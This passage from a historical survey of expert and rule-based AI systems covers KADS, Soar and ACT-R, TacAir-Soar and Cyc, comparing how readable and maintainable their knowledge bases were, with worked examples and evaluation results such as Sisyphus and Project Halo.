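A problem-solving method is a reusable description of how to do one kind of task, such as diagnosis or configuration. Clancey (1985), in *Heuristic Classification*, found the same method in a dozen expert systems, including MYCIN:

1. Abstract the data. A white blood cell count below 2,500 in an adult is "low", and this helps to show that the patient is a compromised host.
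2. Match the result with a category of solutions. Compromised hosts are prone to gram-negative infections, although this link is uncertain.
3. Refine the category. The particular gram-negative infection may be E. coli.

Two of the programs did not use rules, so the pattern did not depend on the notation. It required a fixed list of answers to choose from, which XCON lacked. Menzies (1998), in *Evaluation Issues for Problem Solving Methods*, cites a later report by Clancey, who analysed 176 MYCIN rules in this way and could then produce a version in which 80% of the rules had only one condition. Such a change makes rules like the one about steroids, which had four conditions, much easier to read. But Menzies knew of nobody else who had reported a similar result.

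Chandrasekaran's *Towards a Taxonomy Of Problem Solving Types* (1983) proposed that each kind of task needs its own store of knowledge, organised for that task. These kinds became known as generic tasks. In MDX, a medical program from Ohio State University, diagnosis starts with a broad category such as liver disease. If the evidence supports that category, the program moves on to more specific liver diseases; otherwise it skips them all. A separate program, PATREC, handles questions about the patient's record. If MDX queries PATREC about whether a patient has had an anaesthetic, and the record mentions only major surgery, PATREC returns "possibly". Both programs have an entry for the liver, but each entry contains different knowledge.

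Chandrasekaran pointed out that hospitals work this way too. They do not pair a doctor who knows all the facts with another who knows only how to diagnose. The drawback is that the same fact may have to appear in several places, and a maintainer who corrects one copy may miss another. Chandrasekaran accepted this duplication in exchange for speed.

John McDermott, who had built XCON, took a third approach, known as role-limiting methods. The programmer builds one method into a tool, and the expert enters only the kinds of knowledge that the method uses. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) describes several such tools. One of them, SALT, uses a method called propose-and-revise. To design an elevator, a program built with SALT proposes a value for one part of the design, checks it against the constraints, and revises earlier choices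 if the value breaks a constraint. The expert therefore gives SALT ways to choose values, constraints on those values, and remedies for broken constraints. Each piece of knowledge has one of these roles when the expert enters it, whereas in XCON McDermott had struggled to sort the rules by function after writing them.

### KADS and its layers

KADS and its successor, CommonKADS, came out of two projects that the European Community funded between 1983 and 1994. They were methods for managing the whole development of an expert system, and at their centre was a model of the expertise in three layers:

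- The *domain layer* contains facts about the subject, written without regard to any particular task.
- The *inference layer* names the basic steps of reasoning and the role that domain facts play in each.
- The *task layer* gives the order of the steps and the goal they serve.

Early KADS also had a strategic layer, which controlled the reasoning as a whole.

The domain layer separates KADS from Chandrasekaran's approach. If the facts in that layer do not depend on the task, a diagnosis program and a training program can share one copy. Chandrasekaran doubted that anyone yet knew how to write facts in a form that would serve every task. For instance, a mechanic's rules for tracing an overheated engine to its cause do not cover what the overheating will damage.

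KADS came with a library of models for common tasks, so developers did not have to invent the upper two layers each time. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, count about 20 models in the first version of KADS, compared with six generic tasks. CommonKADS offered far more. Schreiber and Wielinga divide building a CommonKADS model into identification, specification and refinement. If a library model suits the task well, a developer may start from its inference steps and work outward. Otherwise, the developer may start with the domain and task layers and work toward the middle. They warn that there is no single correct model.

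CommonKADS added models of the organisation, the people involved and their communication with the program. These models required a lot of paperwork for a modest program, and Kingston (2007) later suggested a "pragmatic" version for small projects.

The last stage was turning the model into code, and KADS at first gave little guidance on how to do it. The usual advice in CommonKADS was to preserve the model's structure, so that each inference step became an identifiable piece of code, the domain facts went into a separate store, and one procedure followed the task layer. A maintainer could then go from a line in the model to the code that carried it out.

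### One diagnosis written twice

The car that will not start shows what the layers add. A programmer could write the diagnosis as five flat rules:

1. If the engine does not turn and the state of the headlights is unknown, ask about the headlights.
2. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, conclude that the battery is flat.
3. If the engine does not turn, the headlights are bright and the voltage at the starter motor is unknown, ask for the voltage.
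4. If the engine does not turn, the headlights are bright and the voltage is normal, conclude that the starter motor is faulty.
5. If the engine does not turn, the headlights are bright and there is no voltage, conclude that the ignition switch is broken.

A layered model of the same diagnosis might read as follows.

- *Domain layer.* Three faults can stop the engine from turning. A flat battery dims the headlights and lowers the voltage. A faulty starter motor leaves both normal. A broken ignition switch leaves the headlights bright but cuts off the voltage. Checking the headlights takes a few seconds, and measuring the voltage takes ten minutes.
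- *Inference layer.* "Cover" lists every fault that could cause the complaint. "Select" picks the quickest test that would give different results for the faults still on the list. "Obtain" asks the user for the result. "Compare" removes the faults that do not fit it.
- *Task layer.* Cover the complaint, then select, obtain and compare until one fault is left or no test can separate those that remain.

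Both versions ask the same questions and reach the same conclusions, but they don't explain them equally well.

| Question | Flat rules | Layered model |
|---|---|---|
| Which faults can the program find? | The reader must collect the conclusions of rules 2, 4 and 5 | The domain layer lists them |
| Why does it ask about the headlights first? | No answer | It is the quickest useful test |
| Why do bright headlights rule out a flat battery? | No answer | A flat battery would dim them |
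| Why does a flat battery dim them? | No answer | No answer |
| How did it diagnose yesterday's car? | A log of the rules that fired | A log of the steps, if the code keeps one |

Suppose the garage adds a fourth fault, an immobiliser that has failed to recognise the key. This fault leaves the headlights bright, cuts off the voltage and makes a warning light flash. Rule 5 is now wrong for these cars, although nobody has changed it, and the author has to find it and add a condition. In the layered model, the author enters the new fault and its effects, and notes that the other faults leave the warning light off. The inference and task layers would stay the same even if the garage added 300 more faults.

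The layered model can still behave in ways its author didn't expect. If checking the warning light is quicker than checking the headlights, the program will now start every diagnosis with the warning light, even for cars with flat batteries. No statement in the model mentions this change. A reader can work it out from the description of "select", which is easier than comparing hundreds of rules but still requires thinking about two layers together. The task layer also assumes that a car has only one fault. If the battery is flat and the starter motor is broken, the program stops once it finds the flat battery. The flat rules have the same limitation, and it isn't written down in either version.

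### Several teams, one elevator

In the Sisyphus exercises, research groups from several countries applied their methods to the same problem. In the second exercise, their task was to reproduce VT, an elevator configuration program originally built with SALT. The specification included the propose-and-revise method, so the groups had a common starting point.

The schools of knowledge-level modelling did not arrive at a common set of building blocks, and Menzies found little agreement between them on the details of their methods. The basic steps in KADS, such as "select" and "classify", differed significantly from those in a rival library, and researchers who analysed a new subject often produced a new method. Menzies also compared eight models of diagnosis, four of them from researchers in this field, and thought they reflected fundamentally different views of how to diagnose. This fits Schreiber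 and Wielinga's warning that no single model is correct, but weakens the hope that a maintainer who had learned one model of diagnosis could readily understand another.

Sisyphus also tested whether people could predict a program's behaviour from its method. Two participants, Zdrahal and Motta, ran their elevator program on 25 combinations of five speeds and five capacities, all within the permitted range, and it failed to configure an elevator in 13 of them. They blamed propose-and-revise itself, which repairs each broken constraint as it arises and so can miss a design that looks worse at first but would work in the end. Other programs that followed the specification should have had the same trouble, but no other team reported it. Menzies concluded that the others had probably not tested their programs thoroughly. Although propose-and-revise takes only a few sentences to describe, the teams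 apparently did not foresee from the description that it would fail on about half of the permitted range.

The new methods also did not clearly save time. One participant, Yost, used an older approach that searched through possible states, and finished faster than many of the teams that used problem-solving methods. Few teams recorded their hours carefully, so the comparison is rough.

### An experiment with and without models

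Corbridge, Major and Shadbolt published a rare controlled experiment on such models in 1995. As Shadbolt and colleagues describe it, knowledge engineers had to turn transcripts of a doctor interviewing a patient about a respiratory disease into a knowledge base. Nine received a detailed model of diagnosis that researchers had derived from real medical cases, nine received a simple scheme that divided knowledge into strategy, tasks and domain facts, and eleven received no model. The participants had three hours, or two according to Menzies.

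The experimenters compared the results with a list they had compiled themselves without a time limit. According to Menzies, the group without a model did significantly better than the two groups with models, which did not differ significantly from each other. The detailed model should have had an advantage, since it came from the same area of medicine.

This result is evidence against the claim that models help people collect knowledge quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they help people understand a large program. The participants worked on a small task for an afternoon, and those with a model presumably spent some of that time studying it. Of the 55 engineers who agreed to take part, only 29 returned usable work, so the groups were small and may not have been typical. No one had to maintain a finished knowledge base, which is where one would expect a model to help most.

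Some other results were more favourable. Developers using the SPARK, BURN and FIREFIGHTER tools built nine applications in one to 17 days each, compared with 63 to 250 days without the tools. Menzies called this the largest productivity gain he knew of in software or knowledge engineering, but he warned that it is easy in such comparisons to confuse the value of a tool with the skill of the people who developed it.

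Menzies argued that researchers had raised good questions about problem-solving methods but answered few of them. He wanted repeated trials against simpler alternatives, such as ripple-down rules, which had produced working systems without a problem-solving model, though he did not claim that the methods failed. Shadbolt and colleagues, who favoured modelling, agreed that the field tested its ideas surprisingly little, but thought software engineering in general was no better. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* reports a more basic objection from researchers who hold that descriptions written in advance matter less than what people work out while dealing with a problem. If they are right, even a well-tested library of methods would be of limited use.

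### When the model and the code part company

The main weakness of KADS was that a project had both a model of the program for people to read and code for the computer to run, and the two could disagree. Suppose a mechanic reports that a half-flat battery can leave the headlights looking bright. A programmer in a hurry changes the code so that it always asks for the voltage, but doesn't update the model. The next maintainer reads in the model that the program looks for the quickest useful test, and so predicts its behaviour wrongly. Flat rules are harder to understand, but they avoid this problem because maintainers read the same rules that the computer runs.

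Menzies calls a related difficulty the recursive maintenance problem. Any knowledge that helps people maintain a program also needs maintenance, which may require still more knowledge. He also rejects the assumption that faults become obvious once people express knowledge at a high enough level.

One response was to generate the code from the model, so that people would change only the model. SALT did this for VT, generating 2,130 of its 3,062 rules, or about 70%. The other 932 still had to be maintained another way. Birmingham and Klinker note that when such a tool cannot make a change, a knowledge engineer makes it by hand, and the model then no longer covers everything in the program.

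Other researchers made the model executable. By the early 1990s they had designed several formal languages for KADS-style models, and a computer could run models written in some of them. An executable model removes the need for a second description, but it has to contain enough detail to run, which makes it longer and more like a program.

Even with a single description, one change to a method may require several others, and the person making them may not finish. Gil and Tallis wrote scripts that guided people through the remaining changes. In a trial with four people and two tasks, the changes were easier with the scripts. Menzies thought the trial mixed several effects and therefore did not show that problem-solving methods themselves made maintenance easier.

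### PROSE and checked descriptions

AT&T avoided a separate model in a different way. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, describes PROSE, which processed its first order for telephone equipment in August 1990. Its knowledge base consists mainly of descriptions of products and the limits on them, written in a language called C-Classic. The language includes simple rules, but they add restrictions to a description, and the system does not have to choose which one to fire.

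One type of shelf, for instance, has seven slots, which signal packs and monitoring packs share. PROSE therefore limits the signal packs to seven minus the number of monitoring packs. A second formula gives the number of signal packs needed as the number of lines divided by 28, minus the number of common packs, which supply power and connections. A customer who wants 224 lines and one common pack needs 224/28 − 1 = 7 signal packs. If the customer also wants two monitoring packs, the limit is five, so PROSE reports a contradiction and lets the user decide which request to withdraw. The conflict arises whatever the order of the requests, because each one only narrows what is allowed and, unlike rule C in the benefits program, removes nothing.

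C-Classic also compares the descriptions with one another when someone loads the knowledge base, so it catches many mistakes before PROSE handles an order. Its designers kept this checking practical by leaving out negation and general "either-or" statements. Wright and colleagues did not find this a serious restriction. They report that product experts needed only a little help to understand the descriptions and could review them alongside the programmers.

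Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. Soon after the first release, AT&T made sweeping changes to one product. The team changed only the knowledge base, and the separate programs for pricing, engineering and customer service all followed the new design at once. This is good evidence that PROSE was easy to change, although it comes from the system's builders, after about three years of use. They described PROSE as moderately sized, so its record does not show how the approach would work in a system as large as XCON.

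PROSE also kept much of its control knowledge outside the checked descriptions. For the first product, the knowledge base made up only 15% of the code. An ordinary program searched for a suitable configuration, trying those with one equipment frame first, then two, and so on. When some customers wanted to see only certain kinds of configuration, the team had to change that search program, which C-Classic could not check.

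## Large Soar and ACT-R models, 1990–2012

Allen Newell, who proposed the knowledge level, also helped create Soar. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms on which people program models of human thinking. Its closest relative is ACT-R, from Carnegie Mellon University. In both, programmers write much or all of a model's long-term knowledge as rules. Researchers used the models to predict how long people take to do a task and what mistakes they make, and the US military used them as simulated pilots and soldiers.

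The mechanisms that let a Soar or ACT-R model respond flexibly also spread each piece of its behaviour over many rules. This made the models harder to follow, though there was some reason to expect the opposite. Davis and King had found backward chaining easier to follow because it resembles human reasoning, and the programmers of these models wanted the whole program to reason like a person. Soar also gave goals and choices a standard form, whereas XCON's developers had to build subtasks out of ordinary conditions.

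### How Soar and ACT-R run rules

Soar makes one decision at a time. Each decision selects an operator, a named action such as "eat" or "turn left", in three steps:

1. All matching rules fire in parallel. Some add conclusions about the situation, some propose operators, and some state preferences between operators. This continues until no more rules can fire.
2. Soar uses the preferences to select one operator.
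3. Rules that test for this operator carry it out by changing working memory, and the cycle starts again.

If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a subgoal in which other rules can look for the missing knowledge, as Paik, Kim and colleagues explain in *Building Large Learning Models with Herbal*.

Jones, Lebiere and Crossman, in *Comparing Modeling Idioms in ACT-R and Soar*, give an example with three rules. A hungry agent proposes eating, a thirsty agent proposes drinking, and if both proposals are present, the agent prefers eating. The third rule states the priority explicitly, whereas OPS5 programmers had to rely on recency or specificity. Without it, the drinking rule would also need a condition that the agent is not hungry, and such conditions would multiply quickly in a model with many options.

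However, any matching rule can state a preference. Suppose a colleague adds a rule in another file that prefers drinking in hot weather. On a hot day, a hungry and thirsty agent now has opposite preferences. Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal, and the agent's next action depends on which rules respond to that subgoal. To predict whether the agent will eat or drink first, a reader has to find every rule that might propose an operator or state a preference at that moment.

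ACT-R fires only one rule at a time, and its rules can access memory only through small buffers that each hold one item. To make an agent eat before it drinks, a programmer can write one rule that searches memory for hunger and another that searches for thirst if the first search fails. The second rule tests for a marker left by the first, so the order is easy to read. Alternatively, the programmer can write a single rule that searches for hunger and separately set a number for how similar "hungry" and "thirsty" are (−0.5 in the example). If the agent is not hungry, the search may then return thirst as the nearest match. This version is shorter, but its rule does not mention thirst.

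### Actions that stop halfway

Soar drops an operator when the conditions for proposing it stop holding. The Soar project's design guidelines, which a graduate student compiled from a year of conversations with Soar's co-creator John Laird, give an example of how this can go wrong. To make an agent turn toward an object, a programmer writes a rule that proposes a turn based on the object's angle. As the agent turns, the angle changes, and Soar drops the operator before the turn is complete. The rule looks sensible to anyone who does not have Soar's timing in mind. The guidelines recommend recording only whether the object is to the left, to the right or straight ahead, and turning until it is ahead.

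The same mechanism can cause race conditions, in which the result depends on which of several parallel processes finishes first. Suppose the benefits office has an operator for closing a case, which applies only while the case is open. One rule marks the case as closed in a single step, while a chain of other rules looks up the claimant's address, writes a letter and prints it. Soar drops the operator as soon as the case is marked closed, so the office never prints the letter.

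Jones and colleagues found a similar problem in a model of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. One of its ACT-R rules carried out three actions at once, and turning it into a single Soar operator would almost certainly have broken the model. Soar programmers usually avoid such races by splitting the work into several operators that run one after another.

### Fifteen recurring problems

Soar Technology, a company that built simulated forces for the US military, wanted to spare programmers much of this work. In *A High-Level Symbolic Representation for Intelligent Agents across Multiple Architectures*, Crossman, Wray and colleagues (2004) designed HLSR, a language that compilers could translate into either Soar or ACT-R. To decide what the language needed, they listed 15 problems that developers commonly faced in both architectures, with each contributor describing at least two from experience. They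 did not count how often the problems occurred, and they were arguing for a new language, but they had built and maintained such models themselves.

One problem is "process tagging". A simulated tank might start as an object with a location, weapons and a crew. Because other work can interrupt a process at any time, each process has to store its progress, usually on the object. The tank therefore collects labels such as "assessed", "targeted" and "fired on", which describe what the program has done rather than the tank itself. When developers remove a process, they often leave some of its labels behind because it is hard to know which ones other rules still use.

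A second problem is that rules leave some of their meaning implicit. One Soar rule in the catalogue tests whether an agent's partner knows the intentions of another aircraft or vehicle, and whether the agent has a record of those intentions. If both are true, the agent must have learned the intentions from its partner, but only because of how other rules create the two facts. Crossman and colleagues reported that developers consistently misunderstood such code. Developers also had to write many small rules for one simple task, and the order of the steps was implied only by what each rule added and tested.

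Some problems came from the rule languages. In Soar, if a single rule replaced an item with another of the same value, the item disappeared, so programmers had to write two rules for what seemed like one change. Neither Soar nor ACT-R had a simple way to check whether every member of a group had done something, such as acknowledging an order. Programmers instead kept a count or moved each member from one list to another when it was done, which made the purpose of the code harder to see.

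Developers never directly reused knowledge between Soar and ACT-R, and rarely between two models in the same architecture. Crossman and colleagues blamed differences in programming style and skill, along with a lack of support for encapsulation. Encapsulation means hiding a component's details behind a stated interface, so that people can use it without reading its contents. For example, a route planner might calculate an aircraft's fuel by adding up the contents of each tank. If someone reuses it for a vehicle with only one tank, it fails, and the reason may be hard to find. A planner that took only the total amount of fuel as input would work in both.

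The lack of encapsulation was partly deliberate. Rules in both architectures can draw on almost any fact because nobody can list in advance what will matter in a given situation. A simulated pilot on a bombing run should still respond to an approaching missile, even if the rules for bombing don't mention missiles. Crossman and colleagues believed that behaviour is fundamentally hard to divide into independent parts, and that models without such divisions soon become too complex for developers to manage.

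### One decision in two languages

To test HLSR, the team used part of a simulated air traffic task, in which an aircraft asks to change its speed and the program accepts or rejects the request. In HLSR, the decision reads roughly as follows:

- To answer a speed request, choose either "accept" or "reject", attach this response to the request, and send it.
- If another aircraft is in the way, prefer "reject".
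- By default, prefer "accept".

In the Soar translation, just setting up the two choices and attaching the response takes eight rules. In English, they are:

1. When the program has to choose a response, give the new subgoal the name "propose choices".
2. Copy a link to the current plan into the subgoal.
3. If the subgoal has this name and the request has no response attached, propose accepting.
4. If the subgoal has this name and the request has no response attached, propose rejecting.
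5. If accepting is the selected operator, create a response with the value "accept".
6. If accepting is the selected operator and a response exists, attach it to the request.
7. If rejecting is the selected operator, create a response with the value "reject".
8. If rejecting is the selected operator and a response exists, attach it to the request.

No rule explicitly limits the program to one answer. It gives only one because the proposals from rules 3 and 4 both lapse once a response is attached, much as rule A lapsed in the benefits example once rule B had fired. There is also no rule explicitly requiring the program to create a response before attaching it. That order comes from the extra condition in rules 6 and 8.

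The HLSR version is much easier to read, although it leaves some of the order implicit. According to a comment in the code, choosing and sending have no explicit order, so a compiler may try to deal with sending first. The comparison overstates HLSR's advantage, because the team derived the eight Soar rules from the HLSR code using standard templates, and a programmer writing directly in Soar would probably have needed fewer. For the whole test, the version written directly in Soar had 27 rules, while the translated version had 142, of which 54 belonged to a general library.

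For the feasibility test, the team translated the example by hand and ran only the Soar version, which took 752 milliseconds of processor time instead of 140. A prototype compiler could generate some of the Soar rules automatically but could not handle the most complex parts of HLSR. Crossman and colleagues did not know whether the language would work for the very large models it was meant for. They also noted that developers had been reluctant to adopt earlier high-level languages that lacked good debugging tools, and HLSR did not yet have a debugger. Without one, a maintainer tracing a fault in the running program would face 142 rules instead of 27.

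### Six conditions and three ideas

The Soar guidelines suggest a cheaper remedy, which is to keep rules short and give names to the ideas they share. One example comes from TankSoar, a tank battle game. The original rule proposes recharging a tank's health if six conditions hold:

- the program is in the state called "tanksoar";
- the tank's health is below 300;
- the radar shows another tank;
- the tank does not smell another one within a distance of 4;
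- there is no sound;
- there is no incoming fire.

According to the guidelines, these conditions test only three ideas: whether the program is in the right state, whether health is low and whether the tank is in danger. In the revised version, a separate rule checks the last four conditions and records the fact "in danger". The recharging rule then needs only three conditions, and other rules can use the new fact too.

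The name "in danger" seems wrong. Three of the four conditions behind it require that no enemy is close, that there is no sound and that nobody is firing, which suggests safety. The original rule makes sense as an instruction to recharge while an enemy is in view but not yet a threat, whereas the revised rule reads as an instruction to recharge in danger. Both versions propose recharging in the same situations, because Soar does not interpret names. But if a maintainer trusted the name and wrote a rule to flee when "in danger", the tank would flee when things were quiet and stay where it was when under fire.

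### What Herbal's figures measured

Herbal, from Pennsylvania State University, is a higher-level language with a graphical editor that generates Soar rules. Its developers later extended it to ACT-R. Modelers can record why they designed part of a model as they did, much as TEIRESIAS prompted MYCIN's experts to do. Herbal uses these notes and the model's structure to answer questions about the model, including why the model did not do something else.

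Ritter and Haynes, in *An architectural overlay*, estimated that programmers worked three to seven times faster in Herbal than in Soar. They had taught Herbal to more than 60 people but had not run a formal study. Some of the evidence came from one undergraduate who wrote about 30 rules, averaging around three minutes each. This matched the published speed of graduate students using TAQL, an earlier high-level language for Soar, and was about three times the normal speed for Soar.

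Such estimates can be very rough. Ritter and Haynes also describe G2A, a tool that generates ACT-R models, and compare it with two weeks of work by a master's student. In one passage, G2A reduces 60 hours of work to 30 minutes, which is 120 times faster, and in another, it reduces 40 hours to two, which is 20 times faster.

Paik and colleagues later reported a much larger model, for which two programmers used Herbal to produce 541 ACT-R rules in four hours, or about 0.9 minutes of work per rule. The researchers concluded that Herbal cut development time by a factor of ten, but they compared it with older published rates for other tools because they knew of no comparable figures for ACT-R.

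The model performs a spreadsheet task with 14 subtasks in a fixed sequence. A version for novices stores the same task as nine rules and 542 facts, so most of the 541 rules seem to do little more than lead from one step to the next. They therefore probably interact much less than XCON's did. Ritter and Haynes had built models of only 10 to 100 rules and considered it an open question whether Herbal would work for larger ones. All of these figures measure how fast people wrote rules, not whether other people could understand or change the finished model more easily.

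### Rules that the program adds

Both architectures can also create new rules. When Soar resolves an impasse, it can store the answer as a rule, so it does not need the subgoal next time. For example, if it works out that a hungry and thirsty agent should drink on a hot day, it might learn a rule that makes this choice directly. ACT-R can combine two or more existing rules into one. In the HLSR test, Soar learned seven rules and then repeated the task about a quarter faster.

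A learned rule has no author who could explain why it is there. It also makes the model harder to change, because if a maintainer corrects the rules that produced an answer, the learned rule still gives the old answer until the maintainer removes it too. Crossman and colleagues thought it almost impossible to identify larger units of behaviour among learned rules unless a developer had managed the learning very carefully. They had not found a way to translate such rules back into HLSR and suspected this might be intractable.

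The way people write rules also affects what Soar learns, and the Soar guidelines recommend short rules partly because Soar learns more general rules from them. Splitting the TankSoar rule could therefore change what the program learns later, even though it does not change when the tank recharges now. Many practical models avoided these difficulties by not using learning. Jones and colleagues noted that Soar models with hundreds of facts in working memory were mostly practical systems and usually did not use learning.

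### Hierarchy and names in TacAir-Soar

TacAir-Soar, a simulated military pilot, is the best evidence here that a well-organised Soar model can grow large and remain workable. Jones and Laird (1997), in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, reported that it used over 4,500 rules to carry out more than 400 operators. That is about eleven rules per operator, close to the nine per subtask in XCON.

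Military experts and manuals described missions as hierarchies of goals, so the developers organised the model the same way. For instance, destroying a target might include using weapons against it, which might include firing a short-range Sidewinder missile. Someone who knew military doctrine could therefore make a reasonable guess about where a rule belonged.

Other rules responded to events. If the target turned, one rule might calculate a new attack heading, another might record that the target was out of the Sidewinder's range, and a third might propose a longer-range missile. No part of the program spelled out this sequence, but the goal hierarchy limited how far a change could spread. A small turn might not require a new heading, while a large one could lead the pilot to change tactics.

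The developers also moved many calculations, such as those for collision courses, out of the rules and into C code. They did this for speed, but Jones and Laird found that such changes generally also made the model simpler. Anyone who wanted to know how the model calculated a collision course then had to read the C code.

Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, describe how people checked the model's behaviour. Links from the rules to military doctrine, other documents and interviews with experts gave maintainers some of the reasons that MYCIN's rules had left out. People could also inspect the simulated pilot's decisions while it was running. But after exercises in 1998, military experts wanted to understand better what information had gone into those decisions, so the developers made a graphic display of what the pilot was aware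 of and what it decided as a result.

Naming conventions helped keep parts of a Soar model separate. The Soar guidelines advise authors to name the relevant state in a rule's conditions so that the rule does not fire unexpectedly elsewhere. XCON's rules had included subtask names for the same purpose. Soar does not enforce the convention, but the VisualSoar editor can warn about rules that test for undeclared items, including misspellings such as the digit 1 in place of the letter l.

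TacAir-Soar's developers began work in 1992, and Soar Technology later took the model from university research into Air Force exercises. It remained workable for years, although neither paper measured how long changes took or how often they had side effects. Randolph Jones and Paul Nielsen, who both worked on TacAir-Soar, later helped write the HLSR report. Even after working on a large, successful model, they were not convinced that goal hierarchies and careful naming were enough.

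## Cyc and its millions of assertions, 1984–2026

Cyc, a project to write down common sense in formal logic, has several thousand times as many statements as TacAir-Soar had rules. Each statement, or assertion, expresses one fact or one general rule. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 and later ran it through a company, Cycorp, in Austin, Texas. As the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2016) recounts in *Evaluating CYC*, the original plan was to spend ten years encoding 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. (Ernest Davis is not the Davis who built TEIRESIAS.)

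Expert systems such as MYCIN each worked only within a narrow subject, and Panton and colleagues trace Cyc to that limitation. Lenat (1995) illustrated the missing knowledge with the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program needs some knowledge of police and demonstrators to work out who "they" are.

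Cyc avoids one fault of the benefits example. Its assertions mostly state what is true rather than what to do next, so one assertion does not delete an item that another needs. But a new assertion can still overturn an old conclusion, because almost everything in Cyc is true only by default.

### What an assertion looks like

Cyc began with if-then rules and simple records of each thing's properties. By the late 1980s its developers had moved to CycL, a logical language in which they could also express statements about people's beliefs and plans. Two CycL assertions about the relation "biological mother" are:

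- `(arg2Isa biologicalMother FemaleAnimal)`
- `(isa biologicalMother IrreflexiveBinaryPredicate)`

The first assertion means that the second item in any "biological mother" statement must be a female animal, so the child comes first and the mother second. The other means that nothing can be its own biological mother. Cyc's developers defined once the long term at the end, so that they would not have to write the same logical rule for every relation of this kind. This keeps the knowledge base smaller, but newcomers have to look up the term before they can understand the assertion.

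Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give an example of a general rule in a simplified notation:

(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In English, this means that people love their children. The parent comes first in "parent(x, y)", but the mother came second in the CycL example, so a reader has to check the order for each relation. But logic is more exact than English. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but their logical versions differ visibly because only the first is about one person whom all Swedes share.

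The meaning of an assertion also depends on its context, which Cyc's developers call a microtheory. Cyc can list several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and conclude in the real-world context that there are none, without contradiction. Contexts also make assertions shorter, because an assertion in the context for 2023 does not have to mention the year. Contexts do a similar job to the subtask conditions in XCON's rules, but more neatly.

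But a reader must know what each context assumes and which broader contexts it draws on. The context for Canadian professional hockey draws on five others, including those for Canadian sports and for the period after 1900. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, and it could create more by combining them. Ernest Davis cites a 2010 finding by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran that the hierarchy of contexts was 50 levels deep in places, and asks whether this was intentional, unavoidable or careless. Cyc also needs rules for combining contexts, to determine where a conclusion holds when it depends on a fact from one context and a rule from another.

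The table shows how Cyc grew. The figures for 1994 and 2001 come from a mailing list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Finney, 2001). Those for 2012 and 2016 come from Ernest Davis, and the last figure comes from Lenat and Marcus.

| Year | Version | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Full Cyc | About 500,000 rules |
| 2001 | Full Cyc | 1.4 million assertions |
| 2012 | OpenCyc 4.0, free to the public | 239,000 concepts and 2 million facts, mostly classifications |
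| 2016 | ResearchCyc, licensed to researchers | 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts |
| 2023 | Full Cyc | Tens of millions of assertions |

The figures in these sources do not all measure the same thing. The 1994 figure also follows a recent clean-up in which, according to Finney, Cyc's staff cut the database to a quarter of its size by removing redundancies. By comparison, the 1980 rewrite of XCON removed only a third of its rules.

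### Why the parent is smiling

Lenat and Marcus argue that people can trust a system like Cyc because they can examine its reasoning. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get more basic reasons each time, until they reach facts that someone simply entered. Cyc records every step of each argument and the source of every fact and rule in it. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) promotes the product on similar grounds, contrasting it with machine learning, which "can't explain its results".

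Their worked example concerns a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Six general assertions are enough to answer the question:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children. So this parent loves this daughter.
2. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment, and people who see an event know who did what. So the parent knows that the daughter has accomplished something significant.
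3. When people find out that someone they love has done this, it makes them happy, and they smile when something makes them happy. So the parent is smiling.

The program finds this argument by assuming that the parent is not smiling and combining assertions until it reaches a contradiction. A reader can understand the resulting chain without following that search. The chain also includes the kind of intermediate reason that MYCIN's steroids rule left out, but only if someone has entered that reason into Cyc.

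A chain of steps also gives people something to check. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for causal explanations of statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. One explanation led from a mutation through a nearby gene, a protein and a chemical reaction to bone loss in about ten steps. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could look up in the patient database. The correlation alone would not have suggested this check. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many such explanations passed it.

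The main logical weakness of Cyc's arguments is that their steps are only usually true. If each step holds in 99% of cases, independently of the others, a chain of six holds about 94% of the time. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and a chain that long would hold only 37% of the time. A reader could approve every step and still accept a false conclusion. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can lead to errors.

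### A chemistry exam for three programs

Project Halo tested whether readers found such explanations useful. The company Vulcan wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer science questions and explain its answers. According to *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010), Vulcan first had AI experts encode 70 pages of Advanced Placement chemistry, a course that can earn American high-school students college credit.

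Three teams took part, one from Cycorp, one from the German company Ontoprise and one led by the research institute SRI. They had four months to encode the chemistry. Vulcan then locked the programs on its own computers and released an exam of 100 new questions with 168 separately marked parts. The teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their programs' languages, and a panel checked that the translations did not add or omit anything. Three chemistry professors gave each part up to one point for the answer and one for the explanation.

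Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, who were on the SRI team, report the average scores in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (2004). The last column shows the explanation score divided by the answer score.

| Team | Answers | Explanations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | 73% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | 73% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | 65% |

SRI's answers would have earned about 3 out of 5 on the real exam, enough for credit at many universities. Cyc lost some marks on the multiple-choice questions because it sometimes gave more than one letter, which earned no credit. Wrong answers also lowered the explanation scores, because the professors rarely gave points for explaining them. But even relative to its answer scores, Cyc's explanations scored lower than the other teams'.

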